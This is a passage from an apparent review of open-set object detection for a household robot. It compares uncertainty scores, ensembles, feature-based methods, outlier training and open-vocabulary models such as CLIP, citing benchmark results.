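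Sampling also accounts for less of the drop to 8,225 than the comparison with the standard detector suggests. A single pass with an entropy threshold made 12,638 open-set errors at a slightly higher F1 score, and would probably have made fewer at an F1 score of 0.220. More than half of the reduction therefore did not require sampling.

Recall was low throughout. Even the 42-pass detector found fewer than three in ten known objects at its best F1 score, and the true figure may be lower because the scoring counted every correct group as a success. If the detector produced three correct groups on one cushion and missed a second cushion, it would score three successes and one miss, for a recall of 3/4, although it had found only one of the two cushions.

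Each pass took 0.05 seconds, so ten passes take half a second per image and 42 take 2.1 seconds. Miller, Nicholson and colleagues noted that repeating only the part of the network after the first dropout layer would save time, since the earlier layers give the same result in each pass.

They also tested detection on 75 pictures that a mobile robot had taken around their university campus, in places such as an office, a café and a small supermarket. One picture showed people near a drink shelf, an unknown object. The standard detector correctly labelled two boxes "person", but it also labelled the shelf "refrigerator" four times. They then applied an entropy threshold of 0.64, roughly the entropy of a two-to-one split between two classes. Without sampling, this removed both correct boxes and left two of the "refrigerator" boxes, while with sampling it left one "person" box and removed all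 the "refrigerator" boxes.

This picture shows the method working on an unknown object that resembles a known class, but it is only one example. Over all 75 pictures, sampling made 21 fewer errors at the standard detector's operating point. When the researchers allowed as many errors as the standard detector made, sampling gave 363 more correct detections, though they say some of these may be duplicates.

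### Sampling against a single pass

Later tests were less favourable. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, the 2021 paper that introduced GMM-Det, compared single detectors with ensembles of five. It also tested BayesOD, which combines ten dropout passes with a Bayesian rule for merging boxes. It tested BayesOD only on RetinaNet, because earlier work had found that dropout sampling could make Faster R-CNN much worse. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct detections from open-set errors, using whichever of confidence or entropy did better.

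| Detector | VOC | COCO | iCubWorld | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, single | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.800 | 36 |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.771 | 208 |
| RetinaNet, single | 0.818 | 0.839 | 0.766 | 44 |
| RetinaNet, ensemble | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.736 | 217 |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.808 | 357 |

The ensembles were about five times slower than a single detector. They gained at most 0.012 on the two photo collections and did worse on the robot's pictures in iCubWorld. BayesOD helped on all three collections but could process fewer than three frames per second. GMM-Det, which draws boundaries around the classes in a single pass, did better than any of these methods on all three. Robot designers choosing a method in 2021 had little reason to prefer sampling.

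The speed objection has since weakened. DETR, a newer type of detector, starts from learned inputs called queries, each of which produces one candidate box. One way of training it uses several separate groups of queries, then discards all but one group after training. Yang and colleagues keep five groups and process them side by side in a single pass. On a powerful graphics card, the decoder, the part of the detector that processes queries, took 18.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.7 for one group and 53.4 for an ensemble of five decoders. Dropout sampling arranged the same way also took 18.4 milliseconds. Their tests, on street scenes and everyday photographs, measured the quality of the boxes and scores for known classes, so they don't show whether the faster methods reject unknown objects.

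*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) tested dropout and two related methods, one of which randomly skips whole blocks of layers, on Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8x and RT-DETR, a fast detector of the DETR type. The test pictures showed known classes in unfamiliar forms, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos. Accuracy fell sharply as the pictures became stranger, but entropy rose only slightly. Unknown objects may produce a different response, but this is a discouraging result for a method that should report when a detector is facing something it can't handle. Adding the random layers also required considerable retraining. After brief retraining, the detectors tolerated a dropout rate of only about 1%.

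### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Hofman and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison, with 23 methods tested on photographs. The table shows AUROC for some of them. The near unknowns are CIFAR-100 pictures for CIFAR-10, and SSB-hard and NINCO for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
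| Dropout, 100 passes | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ten networks, disagreement | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ten networks, probability ranges | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Ten last layers, shared features | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| DDU, single pass | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP, single pass | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

Even with 100 passes, dropout sampling, the method used in the 2018 experiments, did no better than a single ordinary pass on ImageNet and did worse on CIFAR-10. Ensembles did better, but on ImageNet's near unknowns, using the disagreement among ten networks improved AUROC by only 0.006. A single network with temperature scaling reached 0.788, slightly higher than the ensemble. The ImageNet ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because all its members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness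 of further training. The CIFAR-10 networks started from different random weights, and their gain on near unknowns was 0.029. An ensemble that a robot builder trains from one large pretrained model would have the same limitation as the ImageNet ensemble.

The results also depend on how the networks' outputs are compared. The method based on probability ranges uses the same ten networks. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class, considers every prediction within those ranges, and reports the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among those predictions. This improved all four results and required almost no extra computation once the networks had run.

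The ten last layers differ too little from one another. They all receive the same features, and on CIFAR-10 their disagreement was no better than guessing. If those features omit whatever distinguishes a cat from a cushion, none of the layers can recover it. The query groups of Yang and colleagues also share most of their network, although the decoder that processes them is much larger than a last layer.

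DDU and SNGP try to estimate model uncertainty from a single pass through the network. Both limit how much the network's layers can stretch distances, so that distances between features roughly follow distances between images. DDU then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class, which makes it similar to the boundary methods. SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that should become less certain far from the training examples. But the distance between two images doesn't reliably show whether they contain different kinds of object, since a red cushion and a blue one may differ more in their pixels than a grey cushion and a grey cat.

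Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for good performance across several tasks, and DDU where efficiency matters. Recommending ensembles seems reasonable, since the ensemble was also best on ImageNet at predicting its own mistakes on known classes. DDU is harder to recommend for a home, because its AUROC on ImageNet's near unknowns was almost 0.1 below that of an ordinary network. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a measure of its evidence, were among the weakest, and two of them scored 0.735 and 0.547 on the same near unknowns.

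### When the networks agree

This approach depends on networks disagreeing about objects that none of them has seen. Hofman and colleagues tested this almost directly, with a measure of disagreement that is zero whenever all the networks rank the same class first. It separated known from unknown pictures poorly because the networks usually agreed on the top class for both. The useful disagreement was mostly in the exact probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise found that the KL formula, which uses all the probabilities, was the most reliable of three measures on CIFAR-10, though it warns that the ranking may depend on the test.

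Larger networks may disagree even less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when ensembles average their members' predictions, the disagreement between ensembles vanishes as the ensembles gain members. For example, if the probability of "cushion" varies by 0.2 between independent networks, the average of 100 networks varies by only 0.02. If a large network behaves internally like an average of many smaller ones, two large networks could give similar predictions for a cat for the same reason. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found that measured model uncertainty collapses as networks grow, but it tested only small networks and could not explain the effect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph data converged to nearly the same function from different starting weights. It notes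 that for classification, researchers have reported such a collapse mainly in very large networks or ensembles.

Some researchers therefore force the networks to differ. One method in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, CreRL, starts members of the ensemble with a strong bias towards different classes. Its AUROC of 0.806 on ImageNet's near unknowns was the highest of all 23 methods, but only slightly above the 0.800 achieved using the probability ranges of ordinarily trained networks. Another method, DARE, pushes the weights to be as large as the training data allow, and did worse than an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10. Forcing the networks to differ is unlikely to help much with the cat, because a network that starts with a bias towards "shoe" still has to learn from the training photographs that soft, rounded objects are cushions. It can then apply the same rule to the cat.

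## Fourth view: a classifier trained only on known objects cannot tell

If every network in an ensemble has learned that soft, rounded objects are cushions, adding more networks won't reveal that the cat is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that other methods have the same problem. Methods based on output scores, boundaries or uncertainty estimates mostly start with a classifier trained to tell known objects apart, which engineers then use to decide whether an object is known at all. Its training gives no reason to expect it to do the second task well, and Li and colleagues think no better score can make up for this.

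### What the scores measure

A distance score measures how unusual an object's features are, and a logit score measures how uncertain its label is. The sleeping cat is an unknown object with ordinary features and a confident label, while a known object, such as a half-hidden bag, can have unusual features and an uncertain label.

In the earlier test with dogs, the network correctly named 95% of airplanes, cats and trucks, but a distance score hardly separated dogs from these known objects. Dogs may have been an unlucky choice of unknown object because they resemble cats. But Li and colleagues also trained a small network on only cars and trucks, and it was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks, even though the two look nothing alike to a person. The network had only needed features that separate trucks from cars, and by those features dogs evidently fell on the truck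 side.

The 14 ImageNet classifiers mentioned earlier are closer to what a robot might use. Using confidence to detect unknown pictures gave an average FPR95 of 66.5% across them. The table shows results for three of them on two sets of unknown pictures. One set, ImageNet-OOD, contains classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection that don't overlap with the 1,000 known ones.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, maximum logit |
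|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

These error rates are high, but they don't show what causes them. The features may lack the information needed to recognize that an object is unknown, or they may contain it and the scores may not use it.

### What an oracle finds in the features

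Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, proposed using an "oracle" to separate the two faults. The oracle is a detector trained on the features of both known and unknown pictures. A robot couldn't use one, because training it requires examples of the objects that are supposed to be unknown. But if even the oracle fails, the features are probably inadequate, and if it succeeds, researchers should work on the scores. Garrepalli tested several leading methods and concluded that both the features and the scores needed improvement.

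In theory, we should expect a classifier to learn poor features, because choosing among K classes requires at most log₂ K bits of information about a picture, rounded up. That is two bits for cushion, bag and shoe, and ten for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A classifier could discard everything else and still be perfectly accurate. Real networks keep far more than this, so how much they keep has to be measured.

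Li and colleagues used a linear classifier as their oracle and tested it on two ResNets and two vision transformers. Even when trained on the right examples, it couldn't cleanly separate known pictures from the harder sets of unknown ones. They call the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, "irreducible". That word is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved boundary might separate some of the pictures the oracle confuses.

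They found a second source of error, which doesn't affect the oracle. Most features don't help distinguish unknown objects from known ones, but a distance score uses them all. To measure the effect, they reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, calculated from known and unknown pictures together, and kept the number that worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, this gain accounted for nearly all the gap between the score and the oracle.

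The earlier example with ears shows why. A feature for ears added 81 to the cat's squared distance from the cushion mean, but variation in the 1,023 ordinary features nearly hid it. With only 32 features, including the one for ears, the 95% limit would be about 46 and such cats would average 112, so the robot would easily reject them. However, someone would have to know that ears matter, and a feature for ears doesn't help with a potato ricer. Li and colleagues confirmed this difficulty on real pictures. In one transformer, the directions that best exposed ImageNet-OOD made the score markedly worse at detecting textures and plants.

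Adding a distance score to confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The sum helped some networks with textures but had no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD.

### Learning more about the known objects

The case against Bayesian uncertainty begins with a thought experiment. As engineers collect more photographs of cushions, bags and shoes, fewer networks remain plausible. With unlimited photographs only one would be left, so no networks could disagree about any object. The cat would still be unknown, but the robot would have no way to notice. Li and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the model is different from an object being unknown.

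They illustrated this with the fixed features of a ResNet-18. They trained a last layer on these features to name airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the range of last layers that fitted the data. As they added training pictures, the range narrowed, and detection of unknown objects got worse, approaching that of a single ordinary layer.

The thought experiment assumes that enough photographs of known objects would determine how the network classifies everything else. This is roughly true of one linear layer on fixed features. In a deep network, many settings of the weights could give the same outputs for every cushion, bag and shoe but different outputs for cats. Ensembles of whole networks did much better than sets of last layers on shared features in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, which fits this distinction. The argument is therefore convincing for last layers but doesn't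 rule out a modest benefit from ensembles of whole networks.

Another approach is to model the known objects themselves and reject anything that the model considers rare. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. The odds that an object x is unknown are

p(unknown | x) / p(known | x) = [p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)] × [p(unknown) / p(known)]

A model of the known objects gives only p(x | known). Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature that averages 0 for known objects and 2 for unknown ones, with a variance of 1 in both groups. A perfect model of the known objects is centred on 0 and treats values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred very far below 0 describes the known objects very poorly, but it ranks higher values as less familiar, which raises AUROC to 0.92.

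Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknown objects matter. The theorem also applies to any remedy that Li and colleagues might prefer. It leaves open whether reasonable assumptions about household objects are enough for a useful detector.

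### Missing familiar features

Networks detect many unknown objects, but according to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, this is mainly because familiar features are missing. Under this hypothesis, a toaster gets a low logit for "cushion" because it isn't soft or rounded, and its slots and lever contribute almost nothing.

The blurring experiment divided features into four types, according to whether they respond to an object's presence or absence and whether they count for or against a class. It then compared each unknown picture with the average for known pictures of the class the classifier assigned it to. In the picture with the lowest top logit, weaker responses from features that detect the object and count for the class lowered the logit by 6.23. Features that respond to the object's absence and count against the class lowered it by a further 1.11. The other two types together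 contributed only 0.18.

The hypothesis led to three predictions. One was that extra training classes would help, and the experiment with 80 added classes supported this. Another was that hiding part of a known object would make it look unknown. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540.

The remaining prediction has held up less well. Dietterich and Guyer expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis score because it uses only the features relevant to each class. It did in their tests, scoring 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. But across the 44 later networks that Müller and Hein tested, the Mahalanobis score, even without normalization, had a lower average FPR95 than energy, which is closely related to the maximum logit. The features of stronger networks apparently make distances more useful than the hypothesis suggested.

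Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper. The kittens spent their first months seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines, and could later barely see lines in the other direction. A network may likewise be unable to detect features missing from its training data, so Dietterich and Guyer expect ensembles to help only modestly unless their members learn different features.

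In *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) tried to measure novelty directly. They used a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given image can be written as one set of weights. These weights tend to line up with the parts of the image the network used. Their novelty score is one minus the cosine similarity between the weights and the image, or between the weights and the output of an earlier layer. They add this score to a familiarity score based on the two nearest training examples.

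This reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests, but the overall gain was smaller. Compared with the strongest earlier all-round method, AUROC changed by less than 0.01 on six of eight collections and rose by 0.017 and 0.029 on the other two. The networks had also learned to separate one normal class from a set of outliers, which is easier than naming many objects in a room.

### Features that the last layer suppresses

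In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) agree that logits mostly reflect familiar features, but think the network often contains evidence of novelty as well. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of features, and a feature that is useful only for other classes gets a weight near zero and hardly affects the sum. An unknown object may therefore activate such a feature strongly without lowering the classifier's confidence.

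Suppose a network has features for softness, roundness and ears, and it learned the ears feature to recognize toy rabbits. The weights for the cushion class are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02. A typical cushion has features (4, 4, 0) and a cushion logit of 4. The cat has features (4, 4, 5) and a cushion logit of 4.1, slightly higher than the cushion's, because the small weight on ears means that its ears value of 5 adds only 0.1.

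COSTARR puts the raw features F and the weighted features H, here (2, 2, 0.1) for the cat, into one long vector. It compares this vector with the average vector of the predicted class:

score = normalized logit × ½(1 + cosine similarity)

The normalized logit runs from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest logit among correctly classified training pictures and 1 is the highest. If those logits range from 0 to 5, the typical cushion scores 0.80. The cat's cosine similarity to the cushion average is 0.78, which reduces its score to 0.73. A threshold between 0.73 and 0.80 would reject the cat, even though its logit is higher than the cushion's.

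Rabinowitz and colleagues show the same effect for one ImageNet class in a large transformer called Hiera-H. They compared 40 known pictures with the 40 unknown ones that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logit was 8.96 for the known pictures and 8.14 for the unknown ones, while the average COSTARR score was 0.65 for the known pictures and 0.37 for the unknown ones.

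They also tested the method without the logit, using only the raw features or only the weighted ones. The table gives results on NINCO, the hand-checked set of near unknowns. Each result is the area under a curve that plots the share of known pictures accepted and correctly named against the share of unknown pictures accepted, so higher is better.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
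| Confidence | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Raw features only | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

COSTARR did best on all three networks, which is good evidence that output scores leave useful information unused. The evidence for the explanation, that small weights suppress the crucial features, is weaker. If it were right, the raw features should do much better than the weighted ones, but they did so only on the ResNet-50. On the two larger networks the difference was at most 0.002, and most of the useful information seems to be lost when the network adds the weighted features into a single number. The main comparison also leaves out Mahalanobis++, another strong method that uses the features.

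COSTARR would not help the network that had learned only airplanes, cats and trucks, because dogs had almost the same features as cats. COSTARR depends on the network having learned the relevant feature for some other class, which is plausible with 1,000 classes but much less so with three.

### Training on other objects

The obvious remedy is to show the network some objects that aren't on the list. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training on a large set of miscellaneous pictures, the outliers, so that the network becomes uncertain about them. The loss has two parts:

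loss = average over known pictures of [−log p_y] + α × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k]

The first part is the usual loss for the correct class y. The second is smallest when all K classes get equal probability, and α sets its weight. If the network gives an outlier cat logits of 6, 2 and 1, the second part is 3.02. Its minimum for three classes is log 3, or 1.10, so training pushes the three logits towards each other. The network still has to label real cushions confidently, so it must learn some feature that distinguishes them from the cat.

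Hendrycks and colleagues report significantly better detection in tests on text and on small and large collections of images. When Li and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved for most sets of unknown objects, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

The improvement came with lower accuracy on ordinary pictures of the known classes. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered pictures, which included blurred and noisy images and pictures of the same classes from other collections. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of pictures may also give low confidence on a cushion in bad light. For a robot that has to work in the evening, this could outweigh the benefit of the extra rejections.

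The outliers also need to be checked for known objects. Hendrycks and colleagues published a set of 300,000 pictures after removing those that belonged to the CIFAR classes. A similar set for a tidying robot would be laborious to prepare, because ordinary photographs of homes are full of cushions, bags and shoes. Any left among the outliers would train the network to assign low confidence to the objects it is supposed to fetch.

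The objectosphere loss, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced, also changes the length of the feature vector. It asks for equal probabilities on outliers and adds a penalty:

- for a known object, max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for an outlier, ‖F‖²

Here ‖F‖ is the length of the feature vector, and ξ is a minimum length for known objects. If the last layer has no constant terms, halving the features halves every logit, which lowers confidence just as temperature scaling with T = 2 does. With three classes, a feature vector of zero would give each class 33% confidence. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) reports that, in a laboratory application, the added penalty reduced inconclusive results on known classes from 2.37% to 0.26%.

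A simpler method adds an "unknown" class to the K known ones and trains the network to put all the outliers there. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) compares the three methods using only networks trained from scratch, so that none could have learned about the unknown classes beforehand.

On small CIFAR pictures, all three methods beat ordinary training, by up to 5.9 percentage points on the measure used in the COSTARR table. In the two harder of three ImageNet tests, where the outliers resembled the known classes, outlier exposure and objectosphere often did worse than ordinary training, but the "unknown" class still helped.

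Van den Bergh and colleagues traced the failures to what they call magnitude collapse. If the outliers include cats, training shortens the feature vectors of cats. Cushions share many of those features, so their vectors shrink too and the robot begins to reject cushions. In tests with handwritten digits, some of the outliers looked like the digit 1. Networks trained with the first two methods then accepted and correctly named only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the method and score, compared with more than 96% of the digits that didn't resemble the outliers.

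An "unknown" class avoids the collapse because the network has to give outliers a high probability too, which requires long feature vectors. It also works better with scores that use the vector's length, such as PostMax, which divides the largest logit by that length. In the hardest ImageNet test, PostMax gained 8.3 percentage points with the "unknown" class and lost 1.2 with objectosphere.

Van den Bergh and colleagues conclude that an "unknown" class helps whatever the training outliers are. This is more hopeful than what Li and colleagues concluded from the keyboard and porcupine experiment, that the outliers must closely resemble the objects the robot will meet. Neither experiment settles the matter. Li and colleagues used only two classes of outliers. Van den Bergh and colleagues used many more, but the outliers in their harder tests resembled the unknown objects as well as the known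 ones, which favours this approach.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group, object to putting all outliers in one class in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*. They point out that a toaster and a cat have little in common, and that one huge class can overwhelm the smaller known ones. They create a separate "unknown" class beside each known class by blending one of its pictures with an average of pictures from the others. This raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.956, from 0.942 for a similar method without the extra classes. But the tests were small, and the work on magnitude collapse shows that success on small tests with outliers may not carry over to ImageNet. Blending pictures of cushions, bags and shoes also doesn't add features that none of them have, such as ears.

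### Large pretrained networks

The claim that a classifier cannot tell is hardest to defend for the largest networks. Li and colleagues ran their oracle on twelve networks of increasing size, with ImageNet-OOD as the unknown pictures. The largest, ViT-G/14, had learned from a vast collection of internet pictures through DINOv2, a method that doesn't need labels. The oracle's error on it was still over 5%, which they present as evidence that scale alone won't solve the problem.

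An error near 5% also means that a flat boundary through this network's features has an AUROC of about 0.95, so the features contain most of the necessary information. This doesn't refute the narrower claim about classifiers trained only on known objects, because the network was trained on far more than the known classes. But engineers building a household robot can use such a network too, and have little reason to start from three classes of photographs.

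The robot would not perform as well as the oracle, however. The best of six ordinary scores was consistently worse, and much of the gap closed only when Li and colleagues used pictures of unknown objects to select the relevant features. Even the oracle would make many mistakes at a practical threshold. If the scores of known and unknown objects followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean an FPR95 of about 25%.

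Pretraining can also expose a network to objects that a test treats as unknown. Among 54 networks, Li and colleagues found a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD in those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's pictures. This exposure is an advantage for a robot. Cats are common in internet pictures, so a network trained on such pictures probably has features for ears and fur even if "cat" isn't on the robot's list. Potato ricers are rarer, so the network may have fewer useful features for them.

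Li and colleagues consider an "unknown" class the most natural remedy, but doubt that anyone can choose representative examples for it, because the unfamiliar objects on a road are different each time. In a home, the same objects recur more often. A cat may sleep on the same sofa every day, for example, and its owner could photograph it once as an example of something that isn't a cushion.

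## Fifth view: give the robot a name for everything

With an open-vocabulary model, the owner could prepare the robot for the cat by typing "cat", which is faster than photographing it. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). So many pictures probably include almost every kind of household object. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that a robot able to name almost everything would rarely need to reject anything.

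A correct name is also more useful than a rejection. A robot that rejects the cat as unfamiliar may still try to push it aside, but one that recognizes it as a cat can wait for it to leave.

### How the model compares an image with names

CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers much like the features of an ordinary classifier. The other turns a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into an embedding of the same length. Training moved the embeddings of matching pictures and captions closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the model computes the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and that of every name in the query set, the list of names it can choose from. It then picks the name with the highest similarity. An open-vocabulary detector does the same for each box.

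CLIP converts similarities to confidences by multiplying them by about 100 and applying softmax. The table shows invented similarities for the sleeping cat, with and without "cat" in the query set.

| Name | Similarity | Confidence, "cat" listed | Confidence, "cat" not listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.27 | 95.1% | – |
| cushion | 0.24 | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| bag | 0.20 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| shoe | 0.19 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

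The picture's embedding is closest to "cat" whether or not that name is in the query set. If it isn't, "cushion" gets 97.6%, as it did in the earlier example with an ordinary classifier. Training on internet data only moves the closed-set assumption from the training photographs to the query set.

### Taking the right name off the list

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues measured the effect by testing every picture twice. They first included all the dataset's class names in the query set and recorded the correct answers. They then removed the names of everything labelled in the picture, so any name the model gave had to be an open-set error. In an ordinary detection test, a false box could also be a duplicate, a badly placed box or a confusion between two listed classes, but removing the true names rules these out.

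Six classifiers (CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind) each labelled 50,000 ImageNet pictures, once with the right name available and once without it. With the right name, they answered between 62% and 79% correctly. Without it, each made 50,000 errors, because it had no way to decline. Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold removed too few of these errors. Even with the best-performing confidence score for each classifier, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers also let through so many open-set errors that only 46% to 58% of accepted answers were correct. With a threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct, the classifiers kept at most 11% of their correct answers.

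Accepting everything would have given a precision of 38% to 44%, so the thresholds helped little. The same results give an FPR95 of about 53% to 69% if only correctly named pictures count as known. The test is also harsh because ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds. A model that can't output "Labrador retriever" may output "golden retriever", which would do little harm in a home.

Miller and colleagues compared raw similarity with softmax confidence on five classifiers, and raw similarity was the worse score on all of them. With CLIP, for example, AUROC was 0.722 for similarity and 0.797 for confidence. Dietterich and Guyer had found the raw logit slightly better for ordinary classifiers. Some pictures may match every phrase weakly, so a low similarity to "cushion" would be poor evidence that an object isn't a cushion.

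The seven detectors (OVR-CNN, ViLD, OV-DETR, RegionCLIP, Detic, VLDet and CORA) made between about 20 and 300 open-set errors per image on 4,952 COCO photographs. The highest counts are less alarming than they look because Miller and colleagues set no minimum score. Two detectors averaged exactly 300 errors per image and two others exactly 100, which suggests that these four output the maximum number of boxes allowed. Precision at 95% recall is more informative, and it was at most 22%. The detectors' main weakness was low confidence in correct boxes, whereas the classifiers were too confident in wrong names.

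The detector results also show why AUROC can mislead. ViLD had a higher AUROC than VLDet (0.970 versus 0.928) but made 1,485,600 errors, compared with VLDet's 112,923. VLDet's precision at 95% recall was nearly three times as high.

### Words that mean "none of these"

Most of the detectors already had one extra embedding for background, either a list of zeros or the embedding of the word "background". Miller and colleagues extended this idea by adding many meaningless words, such as "braxl", to the query set. If one of these words matches the picture best, the system rejects the object. The table shows the results for 2,500 of these words.

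| Classifier | Accuracy, no added words | Accuracy, 2,500 words | Errors left out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 57.3% | 35,092 |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 61.2% | 37,738 |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 58.2% | 34,360 |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 68.4% | 22,872 |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 69.0% | 26,110 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 69.1% | 21,230 |

For ImageBind, the words removed more than half of the open-set errors but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the objects in a home are unknown to the robot. If a robot met 1,000 objects, 100 of them unknown, the words would prevent 54 open-set errors but lose 76 correct names at ImageBind's rates. If half the objects were unknown, the words would prevent 271 errors and lose 42 correct names.

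With CLIP and ALIGN, the words mostly prevented low-confidence errors, which a confidence threshold would have removed anyway. With ImageBind, they also prevented confident errors. The string "awy" worked especially well with ImageBind, and nobody has explained why.

Miller and colleagues also tried random embeddings instead of words, with the same average and spread as the embeddings of the real names. The results varied widely. With 2,500 random embeddings, SigLIP's errors fell to 2,258 but its accuracy fell to 21.1%, while CoCa hardly changed. Among the detectors, OV-DETR had the best result. A hundred random words reduced its errors from 1,485,600 to 239,118, and its average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, fell only from 43.0% to 40.1%. With 100 random embeddings, Detic made no errors but kept only 371 of its 14,670 correct detections.

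Real words are a more natural choice. NegLabel, a method that several later ones build on, takes them from a large dictionary and keeps those least similar to the known names. Its score is the share of the softmax total that goes to known names:

score = Σ_known exp(s/τ) / (Σ_known exp(s/τ) + Σ_negative exp(s/τ))

Here s is the similarity between the picture and a name, and τ is a temperature. Dividing by a τ of 0.01 is the same as multiplying by 100. If "cat" is one of the negative labels, the known names in the cushion example get only 4.9% of the total, and the robot rejects the cat without needing to report the name "cat".

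Negative labels can be badly chosen. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that they may include subcategories of known classes, such as "blue-eyed African daisy" when "daisy" is known. CLIP tends to prefer specific names to general ones, so the system can reject a real daisy. A household robot might likewise reject a cushion because "bolster" fits it better. *TINS* (2026) chooses negative labels by their distance from pictures of the known classes instead of from the class names, which matches how the system will use the labels. But any method that keeps only the most distant words may leave out the names of unknown objects that resemble known ones, such as a folded towel that looks like a cushion.

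Miller and colleagues also added real names to the query set that were related to the ImageNet classes, but not the most closely related ones. Both accuracy and the rejection of unknown objects got worse, and they conclude that listing a whole vocabulary may not be feasible. This is good evidence that extra names hurt performance, but weaker evidence about how much the right name helps, because their open-set test always removes it.

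### Newer detectors

These classifiers and detectors date from 2021 to 2023. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) illustrates a further problem with some newer detectors. When Grounding DINO was prompted to find a tractor in an image of a golden retriever, it drew a box around the dog and confidently labelled it "tractor".

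Grounding DINO and a later detector, LLMDet, use attention to mix the text into the image features while they process the picture. Attention gives each part of the picture a blend of the words, in proportions that add up to one. If "tractor" is the only word, every part has to take in some of it. This is the same forced division as in softmax, but it happens inside the network. Other detectors, such as OWLv2, keep the picture and text separate until the final comparison.

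Ruis and colleagues asked detectors to find one class at a time, including classes that human annotators had confirmed were absent. For each absent class, a medium-sized LLMDet produced 2.4 false boxes per image with a confidence above 0.25. The smallest LLMDet had an average precision of 0.464 when false boxes for absent classes were ignored, but 0.140 when the threshold allowed only 0.05 such boxes per image and class. The average precision of OV-DINO, which compares pictures and text only at the end, fell from 0.349 to 0.316.

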